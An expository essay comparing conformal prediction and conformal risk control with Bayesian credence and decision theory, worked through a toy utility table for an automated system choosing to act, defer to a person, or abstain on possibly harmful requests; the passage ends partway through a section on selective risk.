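# Conformal prediction and risk control versus Bayesian credence as a basis for safe decisions

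## What do a coverage guarantee and a credence each claim?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of any predictive model into a set of possible outcomes. A user picks an error rate, say 10 percent, and for each new case the method produces a set that has at least a 90 percent probability of containing the true outcome. This guarantee holds regardless of how accurate the model is or how the data are distributed. Bayesian inference is an older and more general way of handling uncertainty. It starts with a probability for every hypothesis under consideration, revises them as data come in, and ends with a probability for the case at hand.

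Conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee, while Bayesian inference gives a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Both attach a figure such as 90 percent to a prediction, so they are easy to confuse, and a system that confuses them when deciding whether to take a risky action can make a serious mistake.

One small decision problem will serve throughout. An automated system receives requests, most of them harmless and a few harmful, and it cannot tell for certain which is which. It can act, meaning that it carries out the request. It can defer, which means passing the request to a person who sees the truth and then does the right thing. Or it can abstain and do nothing. The (invented) utilities are these:

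| | Request is harmless | Request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +1 | −19 |
| Defer | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Abstain | −0.5 | 0 |

Deferring takes a person's time, which lowers the payoff by 0.3, so it yields 1 − 0.3 on a harmless request and 0 − 0.3 on a harmful one. Abstaining lets down someone with a legitimate need but has no downside when the request is harmful. Ideally, the system would act on every harmless request and abstain on every harmful one, but it has only a model and a record of past cases for telling them apart.

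### How split conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction makes one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the next one is equally probable. Independent draws from a fixed distribution and draws without replacement from a finite pool are both exchangeable. Exchangeable cases need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two yes-or-no outcomes that differ with probability 3/4 and agree with probability 1/4, with both orders of "one yes, one no" equally likely. Knowing one outcome tells you something about the other, but swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A stream of requests whose character drifts from month to month is not exchangeable, because later requests tend to differ from earlier ones.

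The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction. It goes as follows.

1. Train a model, then take n labelled cases that played no part in the training. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly a candidate outcome fits the model's prediction. For a numerical forecast this could be the absolute error. For a classifier it could be one minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate label.
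3. Compute the score of every calibration case, using its true outcome, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − alpha, where alpha is the tolerated error rate, and round up to a whole number k. The threshold is the kth smallest score. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
5. For a new case, collect every candidate outcome whose score is at or below the threshold. That collection is the prediction set.

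With only two labels, a request can receive four possible sets: "harmless" alone, "harmful" alone, both labels, or neither.

If the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, the probability that the prediction set contains the next true outcome is at least 1 − alpha. This property is called marginal coverage, and its proof is short. The scoring rule was trained without the calibration cases or the new case, so the same fixed rule applies to all n + 1 of them and their scores are exchangeable too. Suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal. When all n + 1 scores are sorted by size, including the new case's score at its true outcome, which is not yet observed, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions because the scores are exchangeable.

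If the new score is in one of the first k positions, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the kth smallest calibration score and the set contains the true value. Otherwise, at least k calibration scores lie below it and the set excludes the true value. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − alpha) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − alpha and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can raise the coverage but cannot lower it below the target.

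The guarantee depends on the "+ 1". With 20 calibration cases and an alpha of 0.1, 90 percent of the past scores fall at or below the 18th smallest, but the next score does so with probability 18/21, or only about 86 percent. The rule therefore uses the 19th smallest, which raises the probability to 19/21, or a little over 90 percent. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the same arithmetic gives an infinite threshold at this alpha, so the prediction set is valid but useless because it contains every possible outcome.

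The proof doesn't require the model to be good, but a bad model produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage. They call the choice of score an important engineering decision because it determines nearly all of the sets' usefulness, even though the coverage guarantee holds for any score.

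### How Bayesian inference arrives at a credence

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Multiplying the two and rescaling so the results sum to one gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence.

Suppose one request in 50 is harmful, and a certain phrase occurs in 40 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. Harmful requests with the phrase make up 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 of all requests, and harmless ones with the phrase make up 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The posterior probability that a request containing the phrase is harmful is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0196), or about 29 percent.

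In practice nobody knows the 40 percent and the 2 percent exactly. A full Bayesian treatment puts a prior on those rates as well, updates it on past cases, and then averages. The result is the posterior predictive distribution, the probabilities that the model gives to the next outcome after conditioning on the data. Writing θ for everything unknown in the model, it is

p(next outcome | data) = ∫ p(next outcome | θ) p(θ | data) dθ.

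The overall prediction is an average of the predictions under each possible value of θ, weighted by the probability of that value given the data.

A credence is traditionally interpreted as a betting rate. Shafer and Vovk (2007) write in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that a probability of 95 percent can be thought of as an offer to take either side of a bet at 19 to 1. Carrying out a request in the table above is such a bet, with 19 units at stake to win 1, and it breaks even at a credence of 95 percent that the request is harmless. Whether carrying out the request is better than deferring is a separate question. A credence always depends on a prior and a model, so two people with different priors can reach different credences about the same request without either making an arithmetic mistake.

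### One data set, worked both ways

Shafer and Vovk reprint some numbers that the students of Emanuel Czuber generated in 1900. The students drew balls from an urn holding six, numbered 1 to 6, putting each ball back after noting its number, and after every 100 draws they recorded how often ball 1 had come up. Sorted from smallest to largest, the first 19 counts were

10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 22, 22.

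Suppose a forecaster predicted 100/6 = 16.67 for every count before seeing any of the data. The 19 differences between count and forecast are past errors, and the task is to put a 90 percent interval around the forecast for the 20th count.

For the conformal interval, the nonconformity score is the absolute error. With n = 19 and alpha = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The two largest absolute errors are 5.33 and 6.67, so the 18th smallest is 5.33. The interval is 16.67 ± 5.33, or 11.33 to 22, which for whole numbers means 12 to 22. One past count, the 10, lies outside the interval. The interval doesn't depend on how far outside that count lies, so it would be the same if the count had been 0.

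The Bayesian interval needs assumptions about the errors. The textbook choice is a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, under a vague prior that is flat over the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation. The posterior predictive distribution for the next error is then a t-distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails) with 18 degrees of freedom. Its centre is the average past error, −0.14, and its scale is the standard deviation of the past errors, about 3.3, times √(1 + 1/19). Ninety percent of this distribution lies within 1.734 scale units of the centre, so the next error falls within −0.14 ± 5.9 with probability 90 percent. Adding this range to the forecast gives a count from 10.6 to 22.4, or 11 to 22 in whole numbers. This interval depends a good deal on the size of the worst error. With a 0 in place of the 10, it would run from 7.4 to 24.6.

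The 20th count was 16, which both intervals contain.

The formula for the Bayesian interval in this example is the same one the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1935 without using any prior. He reasoned that, for normal data, the interval will contain the next value with the stated probability whatever the true mean and standard deviation are. The same endpoints can therefore be used to make either kind of claim, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which one a speaker means.

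### What is random in each claim

Deliu and Liseo (2025) compare the two formulas in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*. The probability in the coverage guarantee is taken jointly over the calibration data and the next case. The Bayesian claim conditions on the observed data, treating them as fixed, so its probability concerns only what is still unknown.

Czuber's urn illustrates the difference because its true distribution is known. The conformal 90 percent refers to the whole procedure of collecting 19 counts, computing an interval and drawing a 20th count. Once the 19 counts are in, the interval is fixed at 12 to 22, and about 86 percent of future counts will fall inside it, as calculated from the binomial distribution for 100 draws at a chance of 1/6. The guarantee still holds, because other sets of 19 counts would have produced wider intervals and the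 average coverage over all sets is at least 90 percent. But someone who didn't know about the urn couldn't tell that this interval has 86 percent coverage. For scores without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of a computed interval's coverage. With 19 calibration cases at this alpha, it is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9 and falls below 0.8 about one time in twelve.

The Bayesian 90 percent is a credence that the next count lies between 10.6 and 22.4, given these 19 counts, the normal model and the vague prior. Under the same assumptions, the credence for the conformal interval, 11.33 to 22, is about 87 percent. Someone who knew about the urn would not need the vague prior, and would have a credence of 86 percent that the next count lies between 12 and 22, inclusive, and 89 percent that it lies between 11 and 22. All of these figures are correct, and they differ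 because they are conditional on different things.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, consider it a defect that the coverage guarantee averages over data sets nobody collected. They argue that a frequentist expected loss suits someone who knows the true state of nature but has not seen the data, whereas in practice the data are known and the state of nature is not. Shafer and Vovk grant most of this but still defend the guarantee. They treat the 95 percent as a full probability only before any examples come in. It is safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 on the prediction at that point, but someone who has seen the examples and computed the set may want to withdraw the offer.

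Classification problems with two labels, such as the one about requests, show this most clearly. A prediction set that contains both labels is certain to include the right one, and an empty set is certain to miss it. Both can occur when the method is right 95 percent of the time, but no sane person who saw either set would still bet at 19 to 1 that it contained the right label. They hold that the guarantee still provides knowledge about the run of predictions as a whole, which they consider worth having even when no such probability applies to the single case.

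That seems right, and it is of some use to the operator of a system that handles thousands of requests. But to weigh the harmless column of the utility table against the harmful one, the system needs a probability for each on this request. A posterior predictive distribution supplies those probabilities directly, while a prediction set does not. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) starts from this difference in the type of object: conformal prediction yields a rule for producing sets, which becomes a probability distribution only after someone chooses how to spread probability over the outcomes.

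### Calibrated forecasts

There is a third notion that people confuse with both. A forecast is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, the event happens in a fraction p. Of all the requests to which a calibrated forecaster assigns a 2 percent chance of harm, 2 percent turn out harmful, and likewise for those at 30 percent. (The calibration set of conformal prediction is unrelated, despite the name. It sets a threshold, and nothing about the procedure makes the model's probabilities match frequencies.)

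A credence need not be calibrated. Posterior probabilities would match long-run frequencies if harmful requests arose as the prior and likelihood describe, but they may not if that model is wrong, and the Bayesian calculation can be carried out just as easily in either case. A forecaster can also be calibrated without a prior or model. If 5 percent of requests are harmful, a forecaster who announces "5 percent" for every request is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the system distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

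Marginal coverage is a single rate computed over all cases, whereas calibration requires the observed frequency to match each stated probability separately. If 5 percent of requests are harmful, a method that returns the set "harmless" for every request has 95 percent coverage but misses every harmful request.

### Where the two ideas come from

The mathematics behind the rank argument goes back to Samuel Wilks's 1941 and 1942 papers on tolerance regions, which are ranges computed from a sample that contain a given share of the population whatever its distribution. Conformal prediction itself began with Vladimir Vovk, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. Kolmogorov was interested in what it means for a finite sequence to be random, and according to Angelopoulos and Bates, the nonconformity score derives from his measure of how atypical a single element of a sequence is. Vovk, Alexander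 Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. The original version, now called full conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate outcome, which takes a lot of computation. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version that most people use today. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he, Vovk and Gammerman were writing the first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005).

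The central figure on the Bayesian side is the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as prices for gambles and required only that they be coherent, meaning that no opponent could combine the bets into a sure loss. He also showed that, under the standard axioms of probability, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as though someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every case independently from it. Predicting the next case therefore amounts to Bayesian updating about which distribution was picked. Conformal prediction also assumes exchangeability, but it uses only the equal probability of the ranks, so it needs no prior on the unknown distribution.

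## How does a Bayesian agent choose between acting, abstaining and deferring?

A Bayesian agent works out the expected utility of each option, using its credences as weights, and takes the option with the highest total. Let p be the credence that a request is harmful. The utility table then gives:

- Act: 1 × (1 − p) − 19p = 1 − 20p
- Defer: 0.7 × (1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p
- Abstain: −0.5 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = −0.5 + 0.5p

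Acting beats deferring when p is below 0.3/19, or about 1.6 percent. Deferring beats abstaining when p is below 1.2/1.5, or 80 percent. So the system should carry out a request when p is below about 1.6 percent, defer when p is between 1.6 and 80 percent, and abstain when p is higher.

The phrase from the earlier example appears in 40 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. Finding it in a request raises the probability of harm from 2 to 29 percent, so the system defers. For a request without the phrase, the probability is 0.012/0.9724, or 1.2 percent, so the system acts. If the system couldn't read the requests at all, its credence would stay at 2 percent and it would defer every time.

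The thresholds depend on which options are available. If the system had nobody to defer to, it would switch from acting to abstaining at 1.5/20.5, or 7.3 percent. It would then carry out a request at 5 percent, but would defer the same request if a person could check it at a loss of 0.3.

### Chow's rule

The same decision is simpler to state as losses relative to the best action. Acting on a harmful request loses 19, abstaining on a harmless one loses 1.5, and deferring loses 0.3 either way. The system should defer when the expected loss from acting, 19p, and the expected loss from abstaining, 1.5(1 − p), are both above 0.3.

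This is an instance of C. K. Chow's rule for pattern recognition, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A classifier finds the label with the lowest expected loss, and withholds its answer if that loss is higher than a fixed loss for rejecting. (Chow's "reject" corresponds to "defer" here, because abstaining amounts to treating the request as harmful.) With two labels, a loss of 1 for any error and a loss of c for rejecting, the classifier answers only when one label's probability is above 1 − c. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so a method could make every decision correctly without estimating the probabilities.

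Some people find it hard to assign a loss to abstaining but easy to name an error rate they can accept. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule. Suppose the aim is to answer as many cases as possible while keeping the selective risk, the expected loss among answered cases, at or below a cap. When the true probabilities are known, an optimal strategy is again to pick the label with the lowest expected loss and answer if that loss is below a threshold, possibly choosing at random whether to answer cases exactly at the threshold. The threshold is generally higher than the cap because safer cases bring down the average. If half the answered cases carry a 1 percent risk and half a 5 percent risk, the selective risk is 3 percent, so a 3 percent cap can allow answers to cases with a 5 percent risk.

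All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows, for a pair of classifiers, that the added loss depends on how far the true probability lies beyond the threshold. In the running example, if a system acts on a request because it estimates a 1 percent chance of harm, but the true chance is 5 percent, its expected loss is 19 × (0.05 − 0.0158), or 0.65 units, higher than if it had deferred. Deferring on a request that was certain to be harmless would have added a loss of only 0.3 units.

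### Deferring as buying information

A Bayesian agent can also decide whether to defer by calculating the value of information, which is the expected utility of choosing after learning something minus the expected utility of choosing now. If the system knew whether a request was harmful, it would get 1 on a harmless request and 0 on a harmful one, or 1 − p on average. The value of learning the truth is therefore 1 − p minus the expected utility of acting or abstaining, whichever is higher. This equals the smaller of 19p and 1.5(1 − p). The system should ask whenever this value exceeds the 0.3 utility lost by asking, which gives the same two thresholds as before.

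A question is worth most at a credence of 7.3 percent, where the system is indifferent between acting and abstaining. The answer is worth 1.39 units there, compared with 0.75 at 50 percent, where the system is least sure of the label. At 50 percent the system would abstain without an answer, so it gains from asking only if the requester turns out to be harmless and it can help them.

The calculation so far assumes that the person is always right. Suppose instead they misjudge a fraction e of harmful requests and the same fraction of harmless ones, and the system follows their verdict. Deferring then yields 0.7 − 1.5e on a harmless request and −0.3 − 19e on a harmful one. The lower threshold becomes (0.3 + 1.5e)/(19 − 17.5e) and the upper one (1.2 − 1.5e)/(1.5 + 17.5e).

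| Person's error rate | Act if p is below | Abstain if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 80% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 47% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 32% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 18% |

As the person's error rate rises, the band for deferring shrinks from both ends, but much faster from the top, because a person who wrongly approves a harmful request does a lot of damage. The system should defer the request with the phrase, at 29 percent, if the person errs 10 percent of the time, but refuse it without asking if they err 20 percent of the time. The band disappears at an error rate of about 39 percent.

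A real reviewer's error rate varies from case to case. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for a fixed model and an expert, which is to defer when the model's expected loss on a case exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consultation. Without the expert's loss, this becomes Chow's rejection rule. A model's doubt is therefore not enough to justify deferral, since the expert may be just as likely to get the case wrong. The expert has to know something that the model does not. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) similarly notes that if people were meant simply to trust the model's predictions, the decision could be automated.

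The agent can use the same reasoning to decide whether to get help for the reviewer. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system chooses both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, and a source is worth using exactly when it reduces expected loss by more than its fee. For a request at 10 percent, a background check that cut the reviewer's error rate from 10 to 5 percent would be worth a fee of up to 0.16 units.

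### Why choose this way?

**Savage's axioms.** Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from preferences between actions and assumes no probabilities at all. His main premises are:

1. The agent can rank any two actions, and the rankings are transitive.
2. If two actions have the same result in some circumstances, only the other circumstances affect how the agent ranks them. This is the sure-thing principle.
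3. The agent's ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the circumstances in which they occur.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the agent chooses as though it had a single probability distribution and a utility scale, and maximised expected utility.

The sure-thing principle is the most disputed of these. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets only adds the same payout on yellow to both options, so the principle requires the same ranking in both pairs. No single credence fits these preferences, because the first requires a probability of black below one third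 and the second requires one above it. Someone who still has these preferences after reflection has a reason to reject the principle, and some of the cautious decision rules discussed later violate it. Savage's theorem also doesn't restrict which probabilities the agent has.

**Dutch books.** De Finetti's argument from betting is about credences only. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, sets out its steps:

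1. An agent's probability for an event is the price at which it would regard either side of a small bet on that event as fair.
2. If the agent regards several bets as fair, it should also regard the package of them as fair.
3. The agent should not regard as fair a package that is certain to lose money.

The prices must therefore obey the laws of probability. Suppose a system gives "harmful" a probability of 0.1 and "harmless" 0.8. By those probabilities, 0.1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the request is harmful, and 0.8 is a fair price for one that pays 1 if it is harmless. If the system sells both tickets at these prices, it takes in 0.9 and pays out 1 whether or not the request is harmful, so it always loses 0.1. Bets that are called off if some condition fails extend the argument to conditional probabilities.

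An agent can reject the first premise by naming a higher price for selling than for buying, and many people do this when they know little about an event. An agent who accepts all three premises can still have beliefs that aren't sensible. In a published comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of a coherent person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

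**Wald's complete class theorem.** Abraham Wald judged a decision rule by its average performance in each possible state of the world, so his argument should appeal even to someone who dislikes priors. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

In the running example there are nine ways to assign an action to requests with the phrase and an action to requests without it. Five of them are admissible:

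| Rule | Average utility if harmless | Average utility if harmful | Best if the prior probability of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 1 | −19 | below 0.08% |
| Defer with the phrase, act without | 0.994 | −11.52 | 0.08% to 2.6% |
| Always defer | 0.7 | −0.3 | 2.6% to 16.7% |
| Abstain with the phrase, defer without | 0.676 | −0.18 | 16.7% to 86.7% |
| Always abstain | −0.5 | 0 | above 86.7% |

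The other four are dominated. For example, acting on requests with the phrase and deferring the rest yields 0.706 and −7.78. Deferring all requests with the phrase and acting on a random one in 20 of the others is better in both columns, at 0.715 and −0.86.

Every admissible rule in the table is the best one for some prior, as is true whenever there are finitely many states, observations and actions. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* prove this and a near converse, that a rule is admissible if it is best for a prior giving every state a positive probability. For wider settings, *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) shows that "under some weak conditions", for any rule outside the Bayes class, some rule inside it does at least as well in every state. The class may also need to include limits of Bayes rules. One such limit,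 reached as the prior widens, is the average of a sample from a normal distribution. Under squared error, it is admissible for estimating a single mean but inadmissible for estimating three or more means together, so a limit of Bayes rules isn't always admissible.

The table also shows that admissibility is a weak requirement. "Always act" and "always abstain" are both admissible, though neither depends on the request. Similarly, an estimator that returns 7 regardless of the data is admissible, because no other rule has zero error when the true value is 7.

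The lecture notes include a harder example, due to Ritov and Wasserman. There are ten billion kinds of case, each with its own unknown rate of some event, and the aim is to estimate the average rate from a much smaller sample. Some outcomes are missing, but the probability that an outcome is recorded is known for each kind. With independent priors on the rates, the data provide no information about nearly all of them, so the Bayesian estimate hardly moves from the prior. Weighting each recorded outcome by one over its probability of being recorded gives an unbiased estimate whose error shrinks as the sample grows. This estimate is inadmissible under squared error, since it can exceed 1 and capping it at 1 would improve it, but it is still far more useful than an admissible estimate that does not depend on the data.

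### Why a coherent agent expects to be calibrated

None of these arguments shows that the agent's forecasts are calibrated. A theorem by Dawid seems to show that they are. It concerns a forecaster who gives a probability each day for an event on the next day, having seen all the outcomes so far. Days can be selected by any rule that uses only what is known before each outcome, such as "all days with a forecast near 30 percent". The forecaster must be certain that, if the selection goes on forever, the difference between the average forecast on the selected days and the fraction of those days on which the event happens will shrink to zero.

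The proof defines each day's error as the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero given everything known beforehand, so selecting days before their outcomes are known cannot make it positive or negative. The proof then divides the first selected error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and keeps a running total. This total is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. Its variance never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit, and a standard lemma shows that the average of the selected errors must then go to zero.

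Every probability in this proof is the forecaster's own, so the theorem describes what the forecaster believes and is not evidence about the weather. Dawid found the consequences troubling. Suppose the temperature has come out above the forecaster's median on 80 percent of days. The forecaster regards those days as independent tosses of a fair coin, so the record gives no reason to change the next forecast, and correcting for it would be incoherent.

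Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior guarantees calibration. For any forecaster, one can construct a world in which the probability of rain is a fixed function of the forecast and never equals it. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain then converges to a value other than that forecast.

If the model includes the true distribution and the prior doesn't rule it out, the agent's forecasts will become calibrated under fairly weak conditions. Dawid shows that a simple calibration check may not reveal a wrong model. For example, a forecaster who treats days as independent, and has seen r rainy days out of n, might forecast rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). If rain comes in spells, these forecasts can still match the overall frequency of rain in the long run. The error shows up only in a narrower selection of days, such as those that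 follow rain.

Kadane thought the theorem reasonable as a statement about the infinitely far future, but asked what finite record should ever convince forecasters that they are miscalibrated. Dawid had no exact answer. He advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, and to revise or replace them when they clash with the record, even though this is incoherent. Operators of an automated system can easily follow this advice, since they never had to regard the system as infallible.

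### Does rational choice conflict with exact coverage?

Cyan argued in the LessWrong post *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive?* that calibration and rational decisions do not always go together. Calibration here means that an interval covers the truth at its stated rate whatever the true state is. A Bayesian interval has the stated coverage on average over the prior, but priors that guarantee it in every state exist only in special cases. The follow-up post, *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, uses Wald's theorem that admissible rules are Bayes rules to conclude that a rational agent cannot be perfectly calibrated in full generality.

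The conclusion is right if it means that no general recipe delivers both, but the theorem doesn't show that every rule with exact coverage is irrational. Fisher's interval for normal data, for example, is both exact and Bayesian. Admissibility is a property of the whole rule for getting from data to action, under a given set of utilities, so a coverage rate doesn't determine whether a rule is admissible.

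We can apply two rules to the running example. The first ignores the request and randomly returns both labels 95 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise, so its coverage is exactly 95 percent. If the system defers on both labels and abstains on the empty set, it averages 0.64 on harmless requests and −0.285 on harmful ones. The fourth rule in the table above dominates this one.

The second rule is designed for at least 95 percent coverage among harmful requests and among harmless ones. It returns both labels for every request with the phrase and for a random eleven in twelve of those without it. For the other one in twelve, it returns "harmless" alone. The system acts when the rule returns "harmless" alone and defers when it returns both labels. This rule misses 0.6 × 1/12, or 5 percent, of harmful requests, and no other rule dominates it. By the theorem, it must therefore be a best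 choice for some prior, and it is one when the prior probability of harm is about 2.55 percent.

That prior is a by-product of the 95 percent target, and nobody chose it. If 2 percent of requests are harmful, the second rule averages 0.685 per request, while a Bayesian who knows this rate averages 0.744. If the true rate is 5 percent but the Bayesian still believes it is 2 percent, the second rule averages 0.63 and the Bayesian 0.37.

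## How does risk control set a threshold for acting or abstaining?

A coverage guarantee limits how often a prediction set misses the truth, but an operator deciding which requests to automate usually wants to limit something else, such as how often the system carries out a harmful request. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction from coverage to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The method picks a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below a chosen level, alpha.

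### The threshold rule and its proof

Suppose a model gives each request a harm score between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score is below 1 − λ and defers otherwise. A higher λ makes the system more cautious. At λ = 0 it acts on every request that scores below 1, and at λ = 1 it never acts. Choosing between deferring and abstaining would take a second threshold. For any λ, each calibration case has a loss, which here is 1 if the system would have carried out a harmful request and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can reduce a case's loss but never increase it.

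Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss of case i and B for the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. Conformal risk control chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

(L₁(λ) + ... + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

If no λ satisfies this inequality, the system uses the most cautious setting, whose loss must never exceed alpha. Never acting meets this requirement because it never causes a harmful action. An error is a harmful calibration request that the system would have carried out. With 199 calibration cases and an alpha of 5 percent, the left side of the inequality is the number of errors plus one, divided by 200, so the chosen setting can have at most nine errors.

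The proof compares this rule with a hypothetical one that uses the next case's loss at every setting, which nobody knows in practice. The hypothetical rule chooses the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most alpha. This choice doesn't depend on the order of the cases. If the cases are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ is their average loss, which is at most alpha. The real rule replaces the unknown loss with B, the largest possible loss, so any λ that meets its condition also meets the hypothetical rule's condition. The real rule's choice is therefore at least as cautious. Since more caution never increases a loss, the expected loss under the real rule is also at most alpha.

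Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the truth and 0 otherwise. With Czuber's 19 counts and an alpha of 0.1, the formula allows one miss, which matches the conformal interval computed earlier. (Snell and Griffiths reinterpret the formula in terms of a Bayesian posterior mean.)

The loss can also take values between 0 and 1. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the fraction of a tumour's pixels that a model missed. They set alpha to 10 percent, calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on another 781. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.87 percent, just under the target, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many individual splits exceeded the target.

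A cap has no effect if harm is rarer than alpha. In the stream of requests so far, 2 percent are harmful, so a system that carries out every request already meets a 5 percent cap. By the utility table, that system would average 0.6 per request, compared with 0.68 for deferring everything. To show the cap's effect, I assume from here on that 20 percent of requests are harmful.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

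Like marginal coverage, this guarantee averages over calibration sets, but an operator may calibrate once and then run the system on thousands of requests. If the harm scores are continuous, the nine-error rule gives a true risk above 5 percent for about 46 percent of calibration sets. This is because a setting with a true risk of exactly 5 percent has about a 46 percent chance of producing nine or fewer errors in 199 cases, and when it does, the rule picks that setting or a less cautious one.

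Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues had already addressed this in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021). The user chooses a second number, delta, and the method guarantees that the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most alpha with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the calibration data. For each λ, the method computes an upper confidence bound, which the true risk exceeds with probability at most delta. It then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below alpha both at that λ and at every larger, more cautious value.

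The method fails only if it picks a setting less cautious than the one whose true risk is exactly alpha. This requires the bound at that one setting to be too low, which has probability at most delta. The bound therefore only needs to be valid for each setting separately, but this holds only because the risk never rises with caution.

For losses of 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. If the true risk were 5 percent, the chance of five or fewer errors in 199 cases would be 6.4 percent, and the chance of six or fewer would be 12.7 percent. With delta at 10 percent, the method therefore allows at most five errors.

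| Rule | Errors allowed in 199 cases | Average true risk | Chance that the true risk is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5% | 46% |
| Exact binomial bound, delta = 10% | 5 | 3% | 6% |

With the extra assurance, the system acts on fewer requests, and a cruder bound would make it act on far fewer still. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/delta)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. That is 7.6 percentage points here, so a 5 percent cap would rule out even a threshold that produced no errors on the calibration data.

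### Risk per case and risk per action

Both methods, as used so far, cap the risk per case, and a deferred request counts as a case with no loss. If the system acts on 40 percent of requests, a cap of 5 percent per case allows 0.05/0.4, or 12.5 percent, of its actions to be harmful. This share, the selective risk, is far above the 1.6 percent at which acting and deferring break even. At 12.5 percent, acting yields −1.5 on average and deferring the same requests would yield 0.575, so the system can satisfy its guarantee and still do about two units worse per action, on average, than if it had deferred.

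For a system that acts on 40 percent of requests, alpha would have to be about 0.63 percent to bring the selective risk down to 1.6 percent. The B in the formula contributes 1/(n + 1) even when there are no errors, so the operator needs at least 158 calibration cases, and with exactly 158, none can be an error. A stricter alpha also makes the system act less often, so alpha would have to be lower still to reach the same selective risk. If the system acted on 20 percent of requests, alpha would have to be 0.32 percent and the minimum would rise to 316 cases.

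Which risk to cap depends on what the operator wants to protect. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend capping the risk per case when there is a fixed budget for total harm. A system can stay within that budget while taking a few quite risky actions. They recommend capping selective risk when the system should act only on low-risk cases. The total harm allowed then grows with the number of actions.

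### Testing thresholds one at a time

Selective risk is harder to control because more caution can increase it. Suppose a system would act on 80 calibration requests, of which 10 (12.5 percent) are harmful. A more cautious setting that drops 19 harmless requests and one harmful one leaves 60 requests, of which 9 (15 percent) are harmful. The proofs above don't cover such a risk.

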